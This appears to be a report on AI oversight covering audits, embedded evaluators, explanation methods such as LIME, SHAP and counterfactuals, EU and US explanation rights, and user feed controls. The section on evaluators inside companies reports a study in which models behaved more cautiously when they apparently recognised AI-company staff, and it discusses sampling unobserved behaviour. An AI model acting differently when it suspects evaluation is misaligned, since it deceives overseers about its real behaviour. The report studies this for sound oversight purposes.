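Professional auditors have complained that the accord leaves their role undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not explain who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In her example, an audit firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped design. Customers might read that report as approval of the whole system.

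Desai would require auditors to disclose commercial ties before they begin, use defined criteria, state what they left out and submit their work to independent review. She also argues that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence.

Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on accreditation would bring it business and keep out some cheaper rivals. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the assessment firm A-LIGN, is open about the same interest, arguing that a credible market protects the public and keeps competitors from undercutting careful auditors. This interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, especially about how expensive the required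 audits should be. Desai herself warns that high costs could shut out smaller developers. The interest matters less for the complaint itself, which anyone can check against a document about a page long, excluding signatures.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 12, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. A promise to slow down is hard to verify from outside because most of the relevant work happens before a release. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei therefore suggested AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

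This proposal goes further than the accord because the evaluators would be present while decisions were being made, and their findings would reach the public as well as the board. But it still depends on the company's consent, and Krywko quotes two experts who doubt that it would work as intended. One is Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies existential risk and by his own count has audited about 30 companies that work on AI. The other is Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University who also directs a consultancy.

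Chiodo and Edwards both expect the evaluators to lose their independence. Chiodo describes how an auditor who has a desk and a badge and goes for drinks with the staff on Fridays comes to see them as friends, and then finds it hard to criticise the company. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk is real, but Chiodo also holds that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Giving auditors that access while keeping them independent is hard. US bank regulators face the same problem with the examiners they station inside the largest banks, so they limit how long an examiner stays at one bank. An AI company could accept a similar limit, preferably with someone other than the company choosing the replacements.

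The second objection concerns redaction. Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since a full public account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Edwards argues more narrowly that redaction will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". "Proprietary" could cover almost anything a company knows about its own models, and readers cannot tell which reason applied to a blacked-out paragraph. Amodei's limit on redaction would be easier to trust if a third body saw the full text, as regulators do under the Digital Services Act.

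Evaluators would also have to account for models that behave differently depending on who is asking. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

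A model may respond to an evaluator who works inside a company much as it would to an employee, so the evaluator may see its more careful behaviour. To address this, Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not appear to expect an audit. Evaluators with access to records of ordinary use could do this, but outsiders mostly could not. Steinhardt is not convinced, because samples of past behaviour do not help anyone anticipate new problems.

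Any of these schemes will also need staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because people can't audit work they don't understand. The companies being audited are competing to hire the same specialists.

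## The case for explanations as a tool of oversight

Even an audit with enough staff and full access may measure a gap without showing what caused it. Asplund and colleagues, for instance, found a gap in housing adverts but could not tell which of the companies involved had caused it. Supporters of explanations argue that an overseer who knows only that a system does harm cannot decide who is responsible or order a repair that will work.

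Suppose an audit finds that a lender refuses too many applicants from one ethnic group. The cause may be a penalty for certain postcodes that the scoring model's developer included, faulty records from a data supplier, or a pass mark that the lender set too high. Each cause needs a different fix by a different company. If the postcode penalty keeps appearing in explanations of the refusals, a regulator knows to question the developer first, although the developer still has to say why it adopted the penalty.

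Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under the policy, an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It gave the students no evidence or grounds and did not explain how it was using the tool, so people outside the government could not tell whether the tool was misreading posts or officials were failing to check its results.

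Few people who hold this view want explanations to replace audits. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that an auditor can test a system against a standard even if nobody can explain its outputs. But they also say explainability helps make an audit effective, and they describe the lack of it in complex models as a serious barrier to auditing.

### Three audiences

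An explanation that helps an auditor may be of little use to the official who reviews decisions or to the person affected by one.

Auditors want to know how the system behaves as a whole, including whether it uses postcodes and how often they change the result. One explanation gives them something to investigate, and they can establish a pattern by collecting a few thousand. They can also invent inputs and ask for explanations of the cases they expect to learn most from.

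An official reviewing a single file must decide whether the system's result should stand, so the reasons must be specific enough to check. For example, an official who learns that a flagged postcode lowered a score can look up whether the applicant lives there. This assumes that officials notice what an explanation shows them, which researchers have tested by experiment.

Some reviewers examine models instead of individual files. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes how the US Federal Reserve, in its guidance, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" by independent teams with enough influence to get a model changed. He thinks explanation methods suit this kind of review because the reviewers can weigh several pieces of evidence that would each be inconclusive alone. He is less hopeful about explanations that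 only developers see, because a developer would then supply the information, judge it and decide what to do about it, with no outside forum involved.

The people affected by a decision may be borrowers refused a loan, or any user of a platform that explains why a post appeared in their feed. They usually want to know whether to challenge the decision or what to do differently next time. Most will not read a technical report, so the explanation has to be short.

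### Feature attribution

A small invented example shows how the main methods work. A lender scores its applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 10:

score = 2 × income + tenure − 3 × postcode flag

Income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and tenure is in years in the current job. The flag is 1 for people from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with an income of 4, a tenure of 3 and a flagged postcode scores 8 + 3 − 3 = 8, so the lender refuses the loan. Without the flag, the same applicant would score 11 and get the loan.

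A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. One widely used method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME does not need to see inside the model. It invents many applicants who resemble the real one, runs them through the model and records the results. It then fits a simple linear formula to those results, giving the most weight to the invented applicants who are closest to the real one. In symbols, it looks for the simple formula g that minimises

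Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z stands for each invented applicant, f is the model, and π(z) measures how close z is to the real applicant. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty that keeps g short, and the weights in g are the explanation.

The lender's score is already linear, so apart from the penalty, LIME would recover the weights 2, 1 and −3. The method is more useful when the model is nonlinear. If extra income raises poor applicants' scores a lot and rich applicants' scores hardly at all, no single income weight fits the whole model, but LIME can estimate the weight that holds near one applicant.

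SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, starts from a problem in game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff. It begins with the average score of a comparison group, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the score. Because the effect of a switch can depend on which inputs have already changed, SHAP averages over every possible order. For an input i out of n inputs, the contribution is

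φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have values from the comparison group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

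The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose a different lender takes off 4 points only if an applicant has both a short tenure and a flagged postcode, and the comparison applicant has neither. Switching the postcode first leaves the score unchanged, while switching it after the tenure lowers the score by 4 points. SHAP averages the two results, so it assigns −2 to the postcode and, by the same reasoning, −2 to the tenure.

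In the main example, the inputs do not interact, and each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 4.5 and a tenure of 2, and one applicant in five has a flagged postcode.

| Input | This applicant | Average | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 4.5 | 2 × (4 − 4.5) = −1 |
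| Tenure | 3 | 2 | 1 × (3 − 2) = +1 |
| Postcode flag | 1 | 0.2 | −3 × (1 − 0.2) = −2.4 |

The average score is 10.4, and the three contributions add up to −2.4, which gives the applicant's score of 8. An official who saw this table would know that the postcode lowered the score the most.

However, the result depends on the comparison group. If the lender compared the applicant only with other people from flagged postcodes, the average value of the flag would be 1 and its contribution would be zero. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so an overseer has to know which group the lender used. The choice of attribution method can matter too. O'Shaughnessy cites research in which data scientists had no reliable way to choose between methods that disagreed.

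### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example, the lender could tell the applicant, "You would have got the loan if your postcode had not been flagged." Anyone who reads that sentence learns that postcodes were used, including an auditor who had never suspected it.

An auditor who sees only approvals and refusals would have to find this out by varying the inputs one by one. Raising the tenure to 4 doesn't change the decision, but either raising the income to 5 or removing the flag gets the loan approved. This is quick with three inputs but slow with three hundred. The auditor also has to start from the right applicant, because the flag changes the decision only for people who would score at least 10 but less than 13 without it. Someone with an income of 6 and a tenure of 3 gets the loan with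 or without the flag, and an auditor who tested only that person might clear the lender.

But a truthful counterfactual does not have to mention the postcode. "You would have got the loan with an income of 5" is also true. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how a step in income is weighed against a change of postcode, and there is no natural scale for comparing the two.

Auditors and the people affected by a decision also need different counterfactuals. As Pamuk explains, a counterfactual is useful to the person affected if it concerns something within that person's power, so a good one will not recommend a change of race or gender. Defenders of the method value it because someone who knows how to reverse a decision can make long-term plans, which an unexplained refusal makes much harder. An auditor looking for discrimination, however, needs the counterfactuals that a considerate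 lender would leave out. A simple remedy is for the auditor to request, for each input, the smallest change that would reverse the decision on its own. The lender would then have to report an income of 5, a tenure of 5 and an unflagged postcode.

A company can provide counterfactual explanations without publishing its model or data, so it has less reason to object on grounds of trade secrecy or privacy. People without technical training can also understand these explanations.

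### How explanations can shorten an audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries explanations can save an auditor. In its set-up, a company keeps its model secret. The auditor sends inputs, and for each one the company returns the model's decision and an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a chosen feature, such as the postcode flag. The model is sensitive if at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions.

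If no pair gets different decisions, the auditor must always answer "no". If more than a fraction ε of all pairs get different decisions, the auditor must answer "yes" with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs and needs on the order of (1/ε) × log(1/δ) of them. For example, if the feature changes the decision in 1 percent of pairs and the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of missing this, the auditor needs to test about 300 pairs.

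Yadav and colleagues prove that an auditor who receives counterfactual explanations needs only one query to tell whether a linear model uses a chosen feature. They define the counterfactual as the nearest point, in straight-line distance, that gets the opposite decision. A linear model's boundary between approval and refusal is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle, in the direction given by the model's weights. The auditor therefore only has to check whether the chosen feature changed between the original input and the counterfactual. If it did not, its weight is zero and the model ignores it.

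The loan example illustrates both the proof and its limits. The refused applicant is 2 points short. At the nearest point on the boundary, income is about 0.29 higher, tenure about 0.14 higher and the postcode flag about 0.43 lower. These changes are in the ratio 2 to 1 to −3, the same as the weights. The auditor therefore learns that the lender uses the postcode and how heavily it weighs the postcode against income.

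The theorem treats every input as a number that can take any value, but a postcode is either flagged or not, so no real person has a flag of 0.57. If the lender may name only possible applicants, the nearest one who gets the loan has an income of 4.8, a tenure of 3.4 and the same flagged postcode. An auditor then learns nothing about the flag from the single query. The auditor could learn about it by asking for the change in each input separately, but that takes more than one answer.

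Other kinds of explanation help less in the worst case. An "anchor" is a region around an input in which all or nearly all points get the same decision. Yadav and colleagues show that a truthful company could choose anchors that give the auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves. The auditor would then need about as many queries as it takes to learn the whole model without explanations. More typical anchors helped in their experiments. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, the auditor reached a lower error with fewer than half the queries.

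They also tested decision trees, which reach a result through a chain of simple questions. The explanation for each decision was the chain that led to it, and the auditor searched these chains for the feature of interest. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the average was much lower. For the largest tree trained on credit-default data, which had 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 with random testing. On forest-cover data, random testing was already quick, and explanations reduced the average for the largest tree from 9 queries to 2.

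These results rest on strong assumptions. The auditor must know what type of model the company uses, and the two sides must agree on a method of explanation before the audit starts. The company must also answer truthfully, because the auditor could not tell if every answer came from a different model. The proofs cover linear models and decision trees, which are far simpler than the neural networks behind chatbots. Sensitivity shows that a feature can change a decision, but not how many people it harms or whether its use is illegal. To measure the harm, the auditor still needs the kind of paired test that outside auditors run.

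### Legal rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company.

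A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the customer had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment, and the court enforcing this decision asked the CJEU what the company had to do to comply.

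According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

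In the loan example, a lender could give a true counterfactual that mentioned only the applicant's income, without disclosing that it also used the postcode. The duty to identify the data would require the lender to disclose this.

The Court also limited trade secrecy as a defence. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

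This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, but it can also cover a credit agency that only supplies a score. As the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains, the Court had ruled in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA that the score itself can count as the decision if a bank relies on it so heavily that a low score almost always leads to a refusal.

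Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is wider in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

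The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is open to argument. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but shortly before that, the European Union adopted an amendment postponing the main rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III. The amendment did not change Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. Read literally, the right has therefore applied since August 2, 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that classify a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

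The amended Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender that kept an old scoring model unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. If its decisions were fully automated, the GDPR's rules on such decisions would still apply.

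### Credit refusal notices in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant a "statement of specific reasons". The lender must include every principal reason and describe the factors it actually considered, but it does not have to say how each factor affected the result. The official guidance adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

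One method the guidance accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a linear score like the one in the example, this is the SHAP calculation with all applicants as the comparison group. A lender using this method would have to give the flagged postcode as the first reason and income as the second.

Congress wanted the notices to help people correct errors and improve their credit, but it also expected them to restrain lenders. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender who said the rule makes developers ask, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" If that is typical, the duty to explain prevents some harm before any applicant reads a notice. Other analysts think the notices are rarely clear or practical enough to help consumers much.

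Complex models make the rule harder to comply with. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces it, stated that lenders cannot excuse noncompliance by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The Bureau also warned that explanations based on an approximate model might not be accurate enough. That would be a problem for LIME, which explains a complex model by fitting a simpler one to it. The Bureau had been more accommodating under the first Trump administration, so its interpretation has varied with its leadership. O'Shaughnessy reports that the requirement has nevertheless made lenders cautious and may lead them to prefer models that are easier to interpret.

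### From individual reasons to public justification

Most of these rights give one person an explanation of one decision. Pamuk objects that this can worsen the balance of power. A counterfactual explanation implies that an application was refused because of something about the applicant, and it encourages the applicant to adapt to the system instead of questioning it. She imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must change to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them, and they could not examine the reasons behind it.

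Her alternative is a "system-level justification", in which those responsible for a system justify to the public how it distributes benefits and burdens, using standards set politically. In the loan example, the lender would have to defend using a postcode penalty at all, including its effect on people in the penalised postcodes. This is much closer to what Bovens means by accountability than any list of contributions to a score. The technical methods are still needed, because the public can only demand a defence of the postcode penalty after someone has discovered it.

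The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand both kinds of explanation. The Office may order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems and provide access to them, and it may appoint independent experts and auditors to help. It supervises certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that gives the Office incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined.

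## The case for giving users control and a way to object

An explanation does little for people who cannot act on it. Supporters of user control want people to be able to see what a system does to them, change it and object to it. Much of the research behind this view comes from computer scientists and media scholars who have often worked together, including Karrie Karahalios, Motahhare Eslami, Kristen Vaccaro and Christian Sandvig. They argue that the people a system affects far outnumber its auditors and, in daily use, run into harms nobody had thought to test for.

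Their work suggests that audits, explanations and user control can work in sequence. An audit finds an effect, such as a feed that hides many posts by a user's friends. An interface then shows each user which posts their own feed has left out, and a control lets the user bring them back. Some users will still object, and if many object to the same thing, a regulator or auditor learns where to test next. Only this last step directly serves accountability in Bovens's sense. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately.

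### Audits by ordinary users

In 2020, a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague on a Zoom call. Zoom's software had failed to recognise the colleague's face and erased him. Twitter's own software then cropped the picture so that only Madland, who is white, appeared in the preview. Other users posted test pictures, checked one another's results, and found more cases in which the software favoured white faces. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

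In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for cases like this, in which people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it. The users decide for themselves what to test, often by arguing about it online, whereas researchers make that decision in the crowdsourced audits described earlier.

Shen and colleagues give several reasons why a company's own tests miss faults. Some faults appear only when people use a system in ways its developers did not expect. Others go unnoticed because nobody on the team has the background to recognise them. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes captions for images, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". An engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations"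 when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. An auditor would have to read Persian and think of testing condolences to Lebanese people to find that fault.

The paper collects 15 cases and examines four closely. The most complete cases go through four stages: somebody notices a problem, word spreads, users form and test theories, and the company or someone else fixes the problem. Many efforts stop earlier. On Booking.com, users who distrusted the hotel ratings had few ways to talk to each other, and firmer evidence came only from a researcher's formal audit.

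Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news for more, so their collection cannot show how often users' suspicions are right. In one of the 15 cases, a technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The complaint still gave the regulator something specific to examine, which is what supporters of this view want complaints to do. The case also shows why someone with better data has to check users' suspicions.

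Users seem to be better at noticing harms than at measuring them. Three of the other cases began when experts came across a problem as ordinary users. Sweeney, for example, audited adverts for arrest records after a search for her own name produced one, and Buolamwini began the Gender Shades audit after face-analysis software failed to detect her face.

They can only notice what reaches them, however. Someone who never sees a housing advert has no reason to suspect that other people do.

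### Showing people what a feed leaves out

Facebook's feed had the same problem, since users could not see which posts it hid. According to the website Social Science Space, Karahalios and her team first tested Facebook with a small group of users, then built a display of what the feed did with their friends' posts. Even graduate students had not realised that they were missing some of their friends' posts.

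Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, put such a display in front of 40 Facebook users from the Champaign, Illinois, area. The researchers chose participants to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. They first asked each participant whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's feed. From the answers and the rest of the interview, they concluded that 25 of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. These people thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

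The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program that collected up to a week of posts through Facebook's API. One column showed every post by the participant's friends, and the next showed only those that had appeared in the participant's feed. A second screen grouped friends by how many of their posts had appeared: almost none, about half or nearly all. Participants could move friends between groups. They could also review ten shown and ten hidden posts and say which they would have swapped.

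Fifteen of the 25 who had not known about the filter were very surprised by how long the first column was. Eleven found they had misjudged friends, and seven of those had assumed the friends never posted. Some had taken a friend's silence personally, as did the participant quoted in the paper's title. Across the whole group, 19 people were dissatisfied or angry about posts they had missed.

By the end of the session, much of the anger had passed and 21 participants had come to appreciate the filter, often because the hidden posts were friends' exchanges with each other, such as birthday wishes, that didn't involve the participants. On average, participants moved only 17 percent of the posts but 43 percent of the friends. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because there were three groups for friends and only two for posts, but the 43 percent suggests that the feed was poor at judging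 whom people cared about.

Knowing about the filter was clearly linked with active use, but not with years on Facebook or number of friends. Aware participants opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, and all of them had used a setting to adjust the feed. The six people who had never used those settings were all unaware of the filter. The settings may have taught people that a filter existed, or people who already suspected one may have looked for settings.

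Two to six months later, the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. The paper reports that 83 percent of them had changed how they used Facebook, but it also mentions nine who reported no change, which would make the figure 70 percent. Twenty-one said they now tried to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date, and ten had changed how they dealt with friends, for example by being choosier about what they "liked". Three used Facebook less, including one who quit because she felt the company had lied to her. Satisfaction with the feed stayed the same or rose for 24 people and fell for six.

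These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and the study had no control group. The people it affected most may have been the most likely to reply. But even if none of the ten who did not reply changed anything, about half of the original group tried to influence their feed after a single session in which Eslami and colleagues showed them the filter.

### Finding and understanding the settings

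In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) counted 120 settings on Facebook's desktop site, excluding those for writing posts. They also tested whether people knew about the settings that affect feeds.

The researchers first gave 75 people online a list of 35 possible settings, of which 24 were real and 11 were not, and asked which existed. The average score was 23 right answers, one fewer than a person would get by answering "yes" every time. The researchers therefore used a measure that gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The average was 0.285, and 38 people, or 51 percent, did no better than chance. Confident people were not noticeably more accurate. Many participants did not believe Facebook had settings for personalised adverts, although it did.

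In the second part, 36 people tried to find six settings on their own Facebook accounts, with one to three minutes for each. Every participant struggled with at least one. When asked to delete their account permanently, ten chose to deactivate it, which is only temporary. Nine chose the wrong setting when they tried to stop adverts based on their profile. Facebook was rearranging its notifications page at the time, and people who got the new version took 73 seconds on average to turn off message sounds, compared with 34 seconds for those who had the old one.

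Finally, a researcher took participants through the feed settings one by one and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Of the 35 who took this tour, 33 (94 percent) changed at least one setting. Twenty removed a topic, either because Facebook had wrongly guessed they were interested in it or because they no longer wanted adverts about it, and 14 stopped adverts based on data from outside companies or Facebook's other products.

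The 94 percent shows that people will use controls once someone has found the controls for them. It doesn't show that they would do so alone, or that they got what they wanted. Eight people wrongly thought that changing their advert settings would mean fewer adverts. Another common mistake, also made by eight people, was to think that turning off personalisation would stop Facebook from giving advertisers their personal information, which Facebook says it does not do anyway. People may also be less likely to change settings when there are more of them. All 13 people with the old notifications page changed something on it, but only about a fifth of those with the new page, which had more settings, did.

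Before the study, about 86 percent of participants had unfollowed somebody, which a user can do from a post in the feed, but only about 35 percent had changed any setting found only on the advert preferences page. People seem more likely to use a control that they come across while reading. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend placing settings next to whatever they affect.

### Controls inside the feed

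Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, built a system of this kind, called PILOT, for the social network Bluesky. Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds, but doing so normally takes programming. In PILOT, a user makes three kinds of choice. Sources are the existing feeds from which PILOT collects posts. Filters include or exclude posts by author or keyword. Sorting sets the order, which can be chronological or follow a priority score:

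Priority(p) = −log(2 + Age(p)) + W(p)

Age(p) is the age of post p in hours, and W(p) comes from weights that the user gives to authors or keywords. With no weights, the newest posts come first. Suppose a user gives the word "gardening" a weight of +1. If the logarithm is natural, a gardening post will outrank a brand-new post on any other subject until it is about three and a half hours old. With a weight of +4, it will stay ahead for about four and a half days.

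When the control panel is open, PILOT shows above each post how it calculated that post's score. It also highlights the author and some of the words, and clicking any of these opens a small editor where the user can change its weight or filter it out. The explanation and the control are therefore in the same place, and the user can refresh the feed to see the effect of a change.

Seven people tried PILOT for about an hour each, after a researcher showed them how it worked. All of them reported a greater sense of control. Several said it made them think harder about what they wanted to read, and one liked being able to exclude an author without the social awkwardness of blocking them. But six of the seven worked or studied in science and technology, and the study did not compare PILOT with another set of controls. Two people found it hard to judge how large a weight to use, understandably,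 since three extra points can turn hours into days. Another could not find keywords that would catch political posts and had to push down their authors instead.

PILOT also inherits choices from the feeds it uses as sources. A user who starts from Discover, Bluesky's personalised feed, can reorder its posts but cannot find out why Discover supplied them.

Choi and Chandrasekharan used Bluesky partly because they did not expect large platforms to welcome tools that give users more control. Several platforms have still added such controls. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which lists the short-video topics the system has inferred a user likes and lets the user ask for more or less of them. TikTok has sliders for broad subjects and announced one for AI-generated videos in November 2025. Since early 2026, users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, have been able to ask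 for more or less of a subject for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo".

Naming a topic is easier than guessing keywords, so these controls may suit more people than PILOT would. They also reveal less than PILOT, whose users can check the arithmetic. Someone who moves a slider on TikTok cannot see how much it counts relative to the other information the system has, or tell whether it has any effect.

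### A way to object

Users can change a setting without telling anyone what was wrong with it, so to hold a company to account, they also need a way to challenge what it does.

Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated system repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Many of them appealed, but Facebook didn't change the system until they went to the press. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to distinguish appeals from contestability. A user who appeals asks the company to reverse one decision, while contestability means that users can influence, from within the system, how it makes decisions.

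In nine workshops, 33 people from groups that have had trouble with moderation (artists, LGBTQ+ people, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour) designed their own improvements to it. These mostly aimed to give their communities more representation, and to make companies communicate better and treat users with more compassion.

In an earlier experiment, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several designs for an ordinary appeal with having no appeal at all. None of the designs made people find a moderation decision fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

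That result weakens the case for user control, especially since it comes from supporters of the idea. But it concerns how people felt, and an appeal that restores a wrongly deleted post is worth having even if nobody enjoys the process. Participants' comments may explain some of their dissatisfaction. Besides disputing the decision, they questioned the purpose of moderation and the use of automation, and criticized the whole system as inconsistent. An appeal that can only uphold or reverse one decision cannot address such complaints, although they might be the most useful part of the appeal to an overseer.

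Appeals can also help an overseer find errors. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, points out that deliberate rule-breakers seldom appeal. Appeals therefore tend to concern likely mistakes that matter to the person affected. A regulator with time to read 500 cases would probably find more errors among appeals than among decisions picked at random. However, the regulator could not use appeals to estimate how often the system goes wrong, because they are not a random sample of its decisions.

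Some people with complaints will also be missing from the record of appeals. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are) studied users in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education who had lost posts or accounts, and found worrying loopholes in the automated appeals they had to use. If such users give up, an overseer who counts appeals will see few complaints from some of the groups with the most to complain about.

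### Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act

European law now requires some of these steps. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, which select and rank what people see. As DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains, platforms must set out their systems' "main parameters" in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters and make the options easy to reach.

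These duties are fairly light. According to the law firm Freshfields' guide, *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a platform does not have to list every parameter or disclose their weights. The 1984 rule on airline screens required both the criteria and the weights. Article 27 also doesn't require a platform to offer any options. Few of the people who had never heard of Facebook's filter would have learned about it from the terms and conditions.

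Article 38 does require a choice, but only from very large platforms and search engines, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. For each recommender system, they must provide at least one option that does not use profiling, which broadly means using personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. A feed that lists posts by date would qualify. The company may keep the profiled version as the default, so users have to know that they can switch it off. The article also does not require anything between the two, such as a personalised feed that ignores a person's health or religion.

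Neither article gives users a way to object, but other parts of the Act do. Under Article 20, people can complain to a platform for at least six months after it removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Someone who dislikes how a feed ranks posts in general has no such decision to complain about, but they can complain to a national regulator under Article 53 if they think the ranking breaks the Act.

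### Who carries the burden

Critics of user control say it makes users do the company's work. A company that offers a setting can blame anyone who doesn't use it. Pamuk similarly fears that a counterfactual explanation puts the onus on the refused applicant. The settings study supports this worry. Participants who left a setting alone most often did so because they had no preference or had not noticed a problem, so most people end up with the company's default. The people a system treats worst also have to do the most work, because they have the most to correct.

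User controls are the wrong remedy for some harms. If a site shows fewer housing adverts to Black users, it should not leave them to correct this with a setting. The company has a duty not to discriminate, whatever its users select, and an outside or professional auditor is better placed than users to check that it doesn't. Controls make more sense where people reasonably want different things, such as more posts from a brother or fewer about politics, because no regulator could set those preferences for everyone.

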